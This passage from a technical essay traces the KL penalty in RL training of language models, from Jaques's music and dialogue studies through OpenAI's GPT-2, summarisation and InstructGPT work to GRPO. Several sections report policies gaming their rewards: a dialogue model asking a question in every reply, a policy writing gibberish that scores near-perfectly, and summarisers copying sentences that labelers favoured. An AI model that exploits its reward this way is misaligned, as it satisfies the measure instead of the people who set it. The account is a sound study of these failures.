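| Average logP | 2.07 | 4.21 | higher, according to the reward |
| Average QED | 0.678 | 0.417 | higher |
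| Synthesis penalty | −2.77 | −1.79 | nearer zero |
| Ring penalty | −0.096 | −0.001 | nearer zero |

QED, a measure of drug-likeness, fell by more than a third even though it was part of the reward. Jaques and colleagues explained that training had pushed the model toward simple molecules with more carbon, which are more likely to be valid, easier to make and higher in logP. These gains in reward outweighed the loss from lower QED. They proposed a larger reward for QED and better task-specific rewards, rather than a stronger KL penalty. They did not report a reward-only run for molecules, so it is unclear how much worse the generated strings would have been without the reference model.

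### Learning dialogue from a fixed set of conversations

Two years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave the same approach a new justification in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They wanted a chatbot to learn from people's reactions to it, but not during live conversations, where it might pick up inappropriate behaviour before anyone had tested it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review that discusses this study, adds that early in live training, people would have to talk to a policy that produced mostly nonsense.

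The team therefore put more than 40 existing chatbots online and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. They then trained new policies on these records without collecting any more. The reward combined signs that a user was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, laughter (occurrences of "ha"), longer messages and longer conversations. It was also higher for replies that asked questions or were close in meaning to the user's message.

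#### Why a fixed batch makes estimates too optimistic

Q-learning is prone to the winner's curse that Fox and colleagues had studied, because it uses the highest of many noisy estimates of future reward. Having more actions to choose from makes the problem worse. If all actions are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 1.4 standard deviations with 8 actions, as in a simple game, and by about 4 with the 20,000 words in this chatbot's vocabulary.

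In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy that overestimates an action can try it, get a lower reward than expected and correct the estimate. It can't do this when the data are fixed, so the estimates for words that rarely or never occur in the recorded conversations stay inaccurate. Some of these estimates are far too high, and the policy shifts towards those words. The errors also spread to earlier words, because each word's value is calculated from the estimated values of the words that follow.

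Jaques and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy away from such words. Its log ρ part favours words to which the pretrained chatbot assigns high probability, and those are also more likely to appear in the recorded conversations. They used the entropy part to stop the chatbot from collapsing onto a few repeated replies. They set c to 2 and tested both Q-learning and Ψ-learning with the penalty.

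In the melody experiment, the rules scored every note correctly but left out much of what makes music good. The dialogue study added a new reason for the penalty, because the policy's estimate of a reply's reward could also be wrong.

#### What the raters preferred

The team recruited 90 people to talk to the chatbots for at least three turns and rate them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. The total score is the sum of the five averages and ranges from 5 to 35.

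Ψ-learning with the KL penalty scored 14.67, and Q-learning with the penalty scored 13.98. "Batch Q", Q-learning on the same data without the penalty, scored 11.91. (Its five published averages add up to 10.92, so the total may be a misprint for 10.91, which would make the gap larger.) The difference between the penalised models and the others as a group was statistically significant.

Batch Q earned reward easily by asking a question in every reply and using all 30 tokens allowed, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The penalised models wrote more plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful, which had presumably pleased users in the recorded conversations.

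Batch Q also started from the pretrained chatbot's weights, but without the penalty it quickly diverged from the pretrained model and kept diverging throughout training. The melody network trained only on reward had similarly lost what it had learned from songs.

Two of the other methods help to show what the penalty contributed. One made the value estimates more cautious by running the network several times with random parts of it switched off and taking the lowest result. On its own, this scored 11.07, about the same as Batch Q. The other drew several candidate words from the pretrained model and picked the one with the highest estimated value. It scored 10.58 and had the lowest fluency rating of all. Restricting the choice to plausible words was evidently not enough when the value estimates had become unreliable. (The team had left out one component of that method, which works only with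 continuous actions, and warned that it might be important.)

#### The pretrained chatbot still did better

The paper's most important qualification is that the trained models did not receive higher quality ratings than the pretrained chatbot, although they drew more positive reactions from users. This comparison appears in a footnote, without figures.

The figures appeared a year later, in an appendix to Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. It repeats the 2019 ratings and adds the pretrained model's total of 18.59, almost four points above the best penalised model. The main experiment of 2020 used more data, 45,179 pairs after filtering, and a slightly simpler pretrained chatbot. Eighty new raters talked to each chatbot for at least six turns. The order was similar:

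| Model | Total rating, 2019 study | Total rating, 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained chatbot | 18.59 | 16.03 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 | 11.30 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| Batch Q | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| Batch Q with cautious estimates | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| Best of several words from the pretrained model | 10.58 | 10.17 |

In both studies, reinforcement learning lowered the ratings less when the penalty was used, but people still preferred the chatbot trained without reinforcement learning.

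The training did what it was designed to do. In the 2020 study, users' reactions to the Ψ-learning model were 0.25 standard deviations above average, while reactions to the pretrained chatbot were 0.04 below. But Jaques and colleagues concluded that their rewards did not capture everything people want from a conversation. They considered the method useful mainly when a developer needs specific behaviour, such as politeness, and will accept a lower overall rating to get it.

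The largest loss was in variety. Raters gave the pretrained chatbot 4.05 for diversity, but gave the two penalised models only 2.65 and 2.30, and the trained models also repeated themselves more by an automatic measure. Variety fell even though the objective contained an entropy term and the new reward directly discouraged repetition. The team suspected that, with so little data, the policies had narrowed to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. A KL penalty in this direction does little to prevent such narrowing. When the team trained separate models on one reward at a time, the model rewarded for avoiding repetition was rated highest, at 15.48, still slightly below the pretrained chatbot.

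These ratings do not isolate the new reason for the penalty, because nobody measured how far the value estimates were from the rewards users gave. Batch Q may have failed because its estimates were wrong, because its reward was easy to exploit, or both. An appendix to the 2020 paper reports a cleaner test on two standard control problems, including balancing a pole on a moving cart. In these tasks, the reward defines success, so a policy cannot score well and still be bad. When the data came only from an expert, ordinary Q-learning failed to learn because the expert had never visited many possible situations. In the pole-balancing task, the penalised method did better than ordinary Q-learning, imitation of the recorded actions and the method that picks among sampled actions, whether the data came from an expert, a beginner or a partly random policy.

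In the dialogue study, Jaques and colleagues also argued that implicit human feedback would scale better than explicit feedback. Users could vote each reply up or down but seldom did, and a model trained on their votes received a total rating of 13.00, against 15.40 for one trained on the sentiment of users' messages. RLHF instead came to use explicit feedback. Ziegler and colleagues, who cited the study when they added a KL penalty to GPT-2's training, paid people to compare texts. Their policy also wrote new text throughout training, so it did not have to learn from a fixed set of replies, but it depended on a learned reward model.

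## OpenAI's 2019 experiments on GPT-2

In September 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined KL control with reward learning, in which a network learns a goal from people's choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had used reward learning two years earlier, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, to train agents for Atari games and simulated robotics. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *On learning to summarize* skimmed the 2017 paper and found no mention of a KL penalty. A penalty would have had little to preserve in those agents because they started with no skill, whereas GPT-2 could already write fluent English.

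The OpenAI team used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for four tasks. Two were to continue a story excerpt, one happily and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts.

### What the team kept from Jaques and what it changed

Ziegler and colleagues credited the penalty to the two earlier papers by Jaques. As in those papers, a frozen copy of the starting network served as the reference model, and the penalty was the log ratio between the policy and that model. Most of what surrounded the penalty was different:

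| | Melodies (2017) | Dialogue (2019) | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | Network trained on songs | Pretrained chatbot | GPT-2, with extra training on fiction for the story tasks |
| Reward | Hand-written music rules | Hand-designed measures, mostly of users' reactions | Network trained on people's choices |
| Algorithm | Variants of Q-learning | Variants of Q-learning | PPO |
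| Training sequences | The policy's own | Recorded conversations | The policy's own |
| Weight of the penalty | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed or adjusted during training |

Jaques and colleagues had to build the reference model into Q-learning's value estimates. A PPO policy outputs its probabilities directly, so the trainer can subtract the KL penalty from the reward without changing the algorithm.

The reward model began as a copy of the reference model. For each prompt, a labeler hired through the company Scale AI read four responses and picked the best. Training works as it does for pairs, except that the scores now give each of the four responses a probability of being picked:

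P(labeler picks yᵢ) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / Σ exp(r(x, yⱼ))

If one response scores 1 and the other three score 0, the formula gives the first a 48% chance of being chosen, compared with 25% if all four scores were equal. The labelers' choices were noisy. In the sentiment data, the team found that two labelers agreed on the best continuation 38% of the time, while two of the paper's authors agreed 62% of the time.

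Labelers saw continuations that ended at a full stop between the 16th and 24th tokens. During training, the one remaining hand-written rule gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in that range.

### The three purposes

The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, protecting the variety of the reference model's output. To improve sample quality, the team had already reduced that variety by running GPT-2 at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely and rare ones rarer. At the 0.7 they used for stories, a 90/10 choice between two tokens becomes roughly 96/4. The penalty measured divergence from this sharpened model, so a policy that always picked the rarer token would diverge by 3.2 nats instead of 2.3.

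Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which reimplements the 2019 code, reports that in an informal test without the temperature adjustment, the divergence rose faster than expected and performance worsened.

According to the paper, the KL penalty was also meant to keep the policy near the range where the reward model is valid. In the simpler version of the method, labelers did all their rating before training began, and only on text from the reference model. Divergence from that model therefore roughly measures how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data.

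The team tried another remedy for the same problem, online data collection. Labelers kept rating text from the current policy during training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. The range of text the reward model has been trained on can then shift with the policy, while the penalty still pulls the policy towards its starting point. Online data collection made no clear difference on the story tasks. On summaries, labelers preferred the policy trained with online data about 65% of the time, although Ziegler and colleagues warned that results varied considerably between training runs. These comparisons didn't vary the penalty, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed.

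#### Why the penalty was part of the task

For the story tasks, the penalty was also meant to keep continuations coherent and relevant. The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to choose "the most positive and happy continuation" and to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator. Those for the descriptive task told them to judge the quantity and vividness of physical details. Neither set told labelers to consider whether the continuation made sense or fitted the excerpt. The instructions for summaries did include accuracy and sense, which explains why the paper gives this purpose only for the story tasks.

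The KL penalty would have been necessary here even with a perfect reward, whereas a penalty of this kind usually compensates for some weakness in the reward or the training. If the reward model had predicted the labelers' judgements of happiness without error, the highest-scoring policy would have written the happiest 24 tokens in the language after every excerpt, regardless of the story. The team wanted a continuation of each story, and only the reference model contained information about what could plausibly follow.

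At the optimum, equally happy continuations keep the relative probabilities they had under the original model, and β determines how much happier a less likely continuation must be to overtake a likelier one. Choosing β therefore means choosing what counts as a good answer, and the labelers' comparisons cannot determine that choice.

The choice of reference model also changes the task. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a collection of books, so the reference model gave high probability to continuations that read like passages from a book.

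The division of work may have been less strict in practice. Labelers also learned from about 50 comparisons made by the researchers, and people probably mark down nonsense without being told to. But when all the rated text came from the reference model, labelers saw few incoherent continuations, so the reward model had little opportunity to learn that such text was bad.

### The adaptive controller

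Setting β did not determine how far a policy would drift. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare, since a happier policy might simply have moved further from GPT-2. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a divergence and let the program find β. After measuring the current divergence, the program applied two formulas:

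e = clip((KL(π, ρ) − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The first formula expresses the error as a fraction of the target, and "clip" limits it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. The second multiplies β by one plus a tenth of the clipped error. Suppose the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 15. The error is 0.5, clipped to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At 11 nats the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 5 nats β falls by 2%, which reduces the penalty for further drift.

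These small steps can change β substantially over a training run, since 35 increases of 2% double it and 2 million continuations in batches of 1,024 allow about 1,950 updates. The clip matters most at the beginning, when the policy is identical to the reference model and the error is −1. Without the clip, β would fall by 10% per update. Hugging Face found a starting β of 0.15 in the released code. If the divergence stayed close to zero for 50 updates, β would fall to 0.055 with the clip and to 0.0008 without it.

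β stops changing only when the measured divergence equals the target, so the target is not merely an upper limit. A policy below it faces a weaker and weaker penalty, which encourages it to drift further even if the extra reward is small. An advantage is that the scale of the reward no longer matters. If every reward doubles, the controller can reach the same policy by doubling β.

The target applies to an average over many prompts, so a policy can stay close to the reference model when an excerpt is already cheerful and move much further from it when the excerpt is grim. The controller also reacts too slowly to prevent sudden jumps. When Hugging Face trained a larger GPT-2 with PyTorch's standard version of Adam, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, the early updates were bigger than in OpenAI's code. In one run the divergence reached 17.5 nats, although the target was 6.

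In *Lecture 10*, Lambert traces the controller to the version of PPO that penalized departures from the previous policy and doubled or halved the penalty's coefficient. He adds that later recipes that kept a penalty returned to a small fixed β, and that Hugging Face's training library no longer includes the controller. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation still describes the controller and cites the 2019 paper.

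### Reward plotted against divergence

In theory, each β has one best policy with one divergence. An experiment with an artificial reward suggests that the same β led to different divergences because the main training runs stopped before reaching that policy.

For this experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The reward for a continuation was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive. The policy was a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Because the team could compute this reward for any text, they could estimate the best possible policy's performance without training that policy.

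They drew a large number of continuations from the reference model and weighted each by exp(r/β). Weighted averages over these samples approximate averages under the tilted distribution. The same weights also give the divergence:

KL(π*, ρ) = (average reward under π*) / β − log Z

where Z is the average weight before rescaling. In the earlier example with outputs A, B and C and β = 1, the average reward was 1.02 and Z was 1.983, so the divergence is 1.02 − log 1.983, or 0.34 nats.

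Each β gives one point on a graph of reward against divergence, and together the points trace the highest reward available at each divergence. The curve's slope at each point equals β, so a small increase in divergence raises the highest available reward by about 1 point per nat where β is 1, and by about 0.1 where β is 0.1. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model, so the curve flattens as divergence grows.

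After 2 million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, the PPO policies were well below the curve. They earned less reward than was possible at their KL divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. This plausibly explains the differences between seeds, because runs that stop short of the optimum can stop in different places. It also means that the main experiments did not exactly produce the tilted distribution that was their target.

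The team could not extend the estimated curve to large divergences. Reweighting works only if the samples include enough of the texts that are likely under the tilted distribution, and the number of samples required grows roughly as exp(KL). Each prompt would need about 22,000 samples at 10 nats and 485 million at 20. The PPO policies reached divergences beyond the range of the estimate, and their rewards continued to rise.

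The graph shows the classifier's score, not the quality of the text. According to the paper, the higher rewards came "at the cost of less natural samples", and without any penalty the policy produced gibberish with nearly perfect scores. The graph also can't show whether the penalty keeps the policy within the range where a learned reward model is valid, because the policy was trained directly on the classifier's score.

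The artificial reward also let the team estimate how many comparisons a reward model would need. They simulated a labeler who always chose the continuation that the classifier scored highest, and set the controller's KL target to 8 nats. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, the policy scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's scores.

### Human judgements of the stories

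The tasks that used real labelers had these settings:

| Task | Length in tokens | Temperature of the reference model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuation | 24 | 0.7 | β adjusted to reach 10 nats |
| Descriptive continuation | 24 | 0.7 | β adjusted to reach 6 nats |
| Reddit summary | up to 75 | 0.7 | β fixed at 0.03 |
| News summary | up to 75 | 0.5 | β fixed at 0.1 |

Over 24 tokens, 10 nats averages 0.42 nats per token, so a typical token the policy writes is about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. At 6 nats, it is about 1.3 times as likely.

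Labelers preferred policies trained with only 5,000 comparisons to the starting model on 88% of excerpts for happiness and 86% for descriptiveness. Each result is based on 1,024 excerpts, each decided by a majority vote of three people. Training with 20,000 comparisons made little difference, as labelers preferred those policies to the 5,000-comparison policies only 52% and 53% of the time.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledges that these were the same labelers whose choices had trained the models. The figures show that the policies learned what the labelers rewarded, but they are weaker evidence of coherence, which the labelers were not told to judge.

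The human comparisons produced a better reward than the review classifier. Labelers preferred the policy trained on their own choices to the classifier-trained policy on 77% of excerpts. In a story about a character called Gunnar, the classifier-trained policy began its continuation with "I love this. I love this whole room", which sounds more like a hotel review. That policy also had a KL penalty, so the penalty alone did not ensure a suitable tone.

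The published samples suggest that the human-trained policy stayed on topic. For example, when three characters arrive at a police station, the officer at the counter greets them warmly. But the samples also resemble one another. The paper prints nine continuations from the happy policy, three for each of three excerpts, and seven mention a smile. None of the nine from the starting model does. Nine samples are weak evidence, but a target of 10 nats would easily allow a policy to mention smiles this often. If the starting model mentioned a smile in one continuation in fifty, a policy that kept only those continuations would have a divergence of 3.9 nats from the starting model.

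### Summarisers that copied

The summary tasks used up to 60,000 comparisons, and the labelers strongly approved of the results. They preferred the trained policy to the starting model on 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. They even preferred it to the human-written summaries in the datasets, on 96% and 84%. When Ziegler and colleagues examined the text, however, they found that the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from its source:

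| Source of the summaries | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate summaries, Reddit | Accurate summaries, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| After training on human choices | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised training | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised training, then human choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
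| People | 1% | 3% | not measured | not measured |

Copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions penalised statements that were not in the source but did not penalise copying, and the starting model was usually accurate only when it copied. Accuracy does not fully explain the labelers' choices, though, because they also preferred copied text to human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI concluded that labelers who wanted to work quickly could choose whichever summary copied.

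Labelers slightly preferred an even simpler method, which just copied the first three sentences of the source. They chose its output over the policy's on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

The KL penalty was active throughout, but it made copying cheap. Suppose each sentence is a choice between copying and writing something new. Raising the share of copied sentences in news summaries from 8% to 98% adds about 2.3 nats per sentence, which costs 0.23 reward points when β is 0.1. For Reddit posts, the rise from 4% to 71% adds about 1.7 nats and costs 0.05 points when β is 0.03. The reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's output, so a moderate preference for copying was enough to outweigh these costs. (The actual penalty would be higher if the policy also changed which sentences it copied.)

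Copied sentences are also fluent and relevant, so a penalty meant to preserve those qualities does little to discourage copying. Keeping the reward model within its valid range does not solve the problem either, because the reward model appears to have predicted the labelers' choices well enough, but those choices differed from what the researchers wanted.

The policy copied selectively. Its summaries started with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts and 78% of news articles. When a source opened with an uninformative preamble, such as "hi" or "okay" in a Reddit post, these shares fell to 0.2% and 1.4%. The reference model, from which training started, also skipped preambles, so the paper says the result cannot show that the reward model had learned anything beyond a preference for copying. The policy may have kept the reference model's habit, as a KL penalty encourages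 it to do.

Hugging Face later reproduced some of the experiments. Its team wrote their own version of the code, which matched the training curves of OpenAI's code on the story tasks, using substitutes for datasets that had become partly corrupted or lost. When they ran OpenAI's code on the summary tasks, training was slow and unstable, and they found the copying behaviour difficult to reproduce. The reward rose, but the policy overfitted and wrote poor summaries. They did not reproduce the summary tasks in their own version.

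Starting from a supervised model reduced copying far more than the penalty had. After GPT-2 was trained on the human-written summaries in each dataset and then on labelers' choices, it copied only 6% of its sentences for Reddit and 30% for news. The starting rates of copying cannot explain this, because the supervised model already copied news sentences about twice as often as the original GPT-2. The paper does not explain the difference. On 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, labelers preferred the policy that copied more, and its summaries were also more accurate. OpenAI nevertheless started from a supervised model in its next summarisation project, described in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, and measured the KL penalty from that model.

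## From 2020 to InstructGPT: the reference becomes a supervised model

For its next project, OpenAI kept only one of the four tasks, summarising Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues used models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, they trained each model to imitate summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts. The policy started from this supervised model, and a frozen copy of the same model became the reference. The penalised reward kept its 2019 form, except that ρ now stood for the supervised model instead of the pretrained one.

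### What "staying close" now means

A pretrained model that reads a Reddit post may summarise it, copy a sentence or drift onto another topic. Suppose it writes a proper summary one time in five, and the supervised model does so nine times in ten. A policy that always writes proper summaries is then at least 1.61 nats from the pretrained model, but could be as little as 0.11 nats from the supervised one. With the supervised model as the reference, the KL term barely penalises the policy for summarising, and mainly penalises the ways its summaries differ from those of Reddit users.

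The new reference model also copied less. Stiennon and colleagues measured the share of a summary's adjacent word pairs that also appeared, in the same order, in the post. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, the overlap was 61% after pretraining, 49% after supervised training and 46% after reinforcement learning, so the policy did not become a copier, as the 2019 policy had. The reference model may not be the only reason. The team also trained its labelers closely, and they agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of test comparisons, which made them less likely to take shortcuts such as choosing whichever summary copied.

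Staying close to the supervised model does not guarantee good summaries, because supervised training gives probability to every summary in the dataset, including the poor ones. The model's probabilities help separate summaries from other text, but they hardly help pick the better of two summaries. When labelers compared two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, they chose the one that was likelier under that model 54% of the time. For two summaries from the trained policy, they chose the likelier one 47% of the time, while the reward model's scores matched their choices 62% of the time. Length is probably part of the reason likelihood predicted their choices so poorly, since each extra token lowers a text's probability and labelers tended to prefer the longer summary.

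### Two purposes instead of three

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to explore and deters it from "collapsing to a single mode", or writing only one kind of summary. It also stops the policy from learning to produce outputs too different from those the reward model saw during training.

The missing purpose, keeping the text coherent and on topic, had applied only to the story tasks. Stiennon and colleagues did not comment on the omission, but it no longer applied in 2020, when there was no style task and labelers judged the whole summary. Their instructions listed, roughly in order of importance, whether the summary captured the essence of the post, read clearly, was accurate, served the same purpose as the post, was concise and matched the post's style. An incoherent or irrelevant summary would normally lose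 such a comparison, so the reward model could learn to give it a low score.

The KL penalty became a less exact way to keep the policy near the reward model's training data. Divergence from the reference model no longer roughly measured distance from that data, because in 2020 the team accumulated comparisons from many models over the course of the project. The counts in the paper's appendix add up to about 23% of the final reward models' comparisons including at least one summary from a policy trained with PPO. Nearly 4,700 comparisons included a summary from a policy 19 nats away from the supervised model. A policy could therefore be far from the reference model and still write text similar to the reward model's training data.

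In the final human evaluations, every model picked the most likely token at each step, so it produced one fixed summary per post. Variety therefore had no direct effect on the results, and the entropy bonus could improve them only by helping the policy learn.

### Coefficients and divergences

Stiennon and colleagues listed the coefficient and the resulting divergence for six policies. The last two rows below are the final policies. The others are earlier ones whose summaries the team used to train reward models.

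| Policy's parameters | Reward model | β | KL(π, ρ) in nats | Average penalty (β × KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | first version | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 billion | third version | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 1.3 billion | third version | 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| 1.3 billion | third version | 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| 1.3 billion | final version | 0.05 | 18.0 | 0.90 |
| 6.7 billion | final version | 0.05 | 14.0 | 0.70 |

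The three policies trained on the third reward model share a reference model. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five, not far from the factor of four that the formula for the tilted distribution predicts when rewards are normally distributed under the reference model. In that case, the divergence at the optimum is the variance of the reward divided by 2β².

Because the reward is in log odds, the penalty can be converted into a preference rate. The smaller final policy's penalty averaged 0.90 points. The reward model predicts that a response scoring 0.90 points higher than another will be preferred 71% of the time.

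The policy's KL divergence of 18 nats from the supervised model would in principle allow it to discard all but one in 66 million of that model's summaries. Spread over 48 tokens, the length limit for summaries, this is 0.38 nats per token, close to the 0.42 for the happy story continuations in 2019. The policy therefore moved about as far from its reference per token as the 2019 policy had, but the reference was now a supervised model.

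### The divergence of best-of-N sampling

The same paper describes best-of-N sampling, which improves summaries without training the policy. It draws N summaries from the supervised model, here at a temperature of 0.7, and keeps the one with the highest reward. This selection makes some summaries more likely than they were under the supervised model, so the resulting distribution has a KL divergence from that model.

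To calculate it, rank all texts by reward and let u be the share of the model's output that scores lower than a given text. For a single random draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N draws falls below u only if every draw does, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives N·u^(N−1), the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a text at rank u. The log ratio is therefore

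log N + (N − 1) log u

The KL divergence is the average of this over the selected texts. The average of log u over those texts is

∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log u du = −1/N

and substituting it gives

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 1.20 nats for N = 8, 3.17 nats (4.16 − 0.98) for N = 64, and 5.24 nats for N = 512. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, best-of-N sampling would need about 180 million samples per post to reach 18 nats.

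At the same average reward, labelers judged summaries from best-of-N sampling and PPO to be similar in quality, but the PPO policies were further from the supervised model. The derivation suggests this is because PPO training can also change the text in ways that earn no reward, which adds to the divergence. Best-of-N sampling changes a text's probability only according to its reward rank, so texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, as they do in the tilted distribution.

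Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many later papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that u varies continuously, but a language model may produce the same text more than once, and a repeated text adds no new option. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. With enough samples, selection nearly always returns the better output, and the divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and keeps rising as N grows.

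Beirami and colleagues also bounded the error. If no text has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 64 and δ at one in a million, that is 0.008 nats. The formula is reliable when the samples are unlikely to contain duplicates. This is plausible for summaries of several dozen tokens, but much less so for one-word answers. The comparison with PPO holds either way, because any correction would put best-of-N sampling closer to the supervised model.

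### InstructGPT's penalty

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a far wider range of tasks. They wanted GPT-3 to follow whatever instructions OpenAI's customers sent it, from brainstorming requests to questions. About 40 contractors wrote example responses for supervised training and ranked the models' outputs for the reward model. The team trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and, as in 2020, penalized their KL divergence from a supervised model.

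The supervised model that served as starting point and reference was trained for two passes through the example responses, with 10% pretraining text mixed in because the team found that this helped PPO. The supervised baseline in the paper's main results is a different model, trained for 16 passes.

The penalty coefficient was 0.02. The reward was again in log odds, so each nat of divergence reduced it by two-fifths as much as in the final summarisation runs. Responses could also be up to 1,000 tokens long, so the total divergence could be much larger than for a summary.

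In human ratings reported in an appendix, models trained with a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 did best, while those trained with 0 or 2 did poorly. This is direct evidence that the penalty improved the responses people saw, but it does not show how, because removing the penalty removes all its effects at once.

Over three papers, the list of stated purposes had shrunk to one:

| Stated purpose | GPT-2 (2019) | Summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
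|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, to keep the output varied | yes | yes | not mentioned |
| Keep the policy where the reward model can be trusted | yes | yes | yes |
| Keep text coherent and on topic when labelers judge only style | yes | not mentioned | not mentioned |

All three papers used the same formula, so it still affected variety and coherence after the researchers stopped listing those effects.

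### A second term to preserve abilities

With the KL penalty alone, reinforcement learning made the models worse at several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with making a model follow instructions. To reduce it, they added a term for ordinary next-token prediction, which gives the full objective

E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

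In the second average, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The team set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response the policy generated. They called this variant PPO-ptx, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to it.

The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO with KL penalty | PPO-ptx |
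|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The prediction term recovered most of the losses and had little effect on labelers' preferences. But when the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

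Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a larger KL penalty could do the same job, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model with γ set to zero. Because a supervised reference may have lost some abilities, they used the original pretrained GPT model as the reference. They raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Measuring the penalty from the supervised model instead gave similar results.

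They concluded that the pretraining data were critical. One likely explanation is that the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers. The same network weights also determine how the model answers a DROP question, so training can change that answer without increasing the penalty. The prediction term, which resembles the one Paulus and his colleagues combined with a reward in 2017, covers a much wider range of text.

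Beirami and colleagues, like many others, treat a small KL divergence as implying that the reference model's capabilities largely survive. The InstructGPT experiment suggests that this is safe to assume only for prompts like those on which the divergence was measured.

### From the reward to the loss

Later algorithms moved the penalty out of the reward. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, adds a separate term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

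ρ/π − 1 − log (ρ/π)

When both models can produce the same texts, this averages to the KL divergence over the policy's texts, and unlike the plain log ratio it is never negative. But Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, argue that a good estimate of the divergence can still be a poor training signal. They compared how strongly each version pushes a text's probability back towards the reference model:

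| Probability under the policy | Penalty in the reward, log(π/ρ) | GRPO's loss term, 1 − ρ/π |
|---|---|---|
| ten times the reference model's | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| equal to the reference model's | 0 | 0 |
| a tenth of the reference model's | −2.3 | −9 |

GRPO's term approximates the original penalty and is accurate when the two models nearly agree. Its push is weak against text the policy overuses, never exceeding 1, but can become very large for text the policy has made rare. If the samples come from the current policy, the average of these pushes is exactly the gradient of KL(ρ, π), the divergence in the other direction. In effect, the new formula partly reverses which departures from the reference model are penalized most.

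Liu and colleagues also showed that using the plain log ratio as a loss does not restrain the policy on average, while using half the squared log ratio gives the same gradient as putting the penalty in the reward. ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs, uses this squared form and periodically resets the reference model, which allows the policy to move further from its starting point.

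## Does the penalty keep text fluent and varied?

The argument that the KL penalty keeps text fluent rests on four claims:

1. The reward does not measure fluency.
2. A policy that trains only on the reward will therefore lose it.
3. The reference model does measure fluency, since it gives ordinary English a far higher probability than gibberish.
4. Penalising departures from the reference model therefore preserves fluency.

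Variety needs a separate argument, because a policy can write fluent English and still write the same thing every time.

### Training without the penalty

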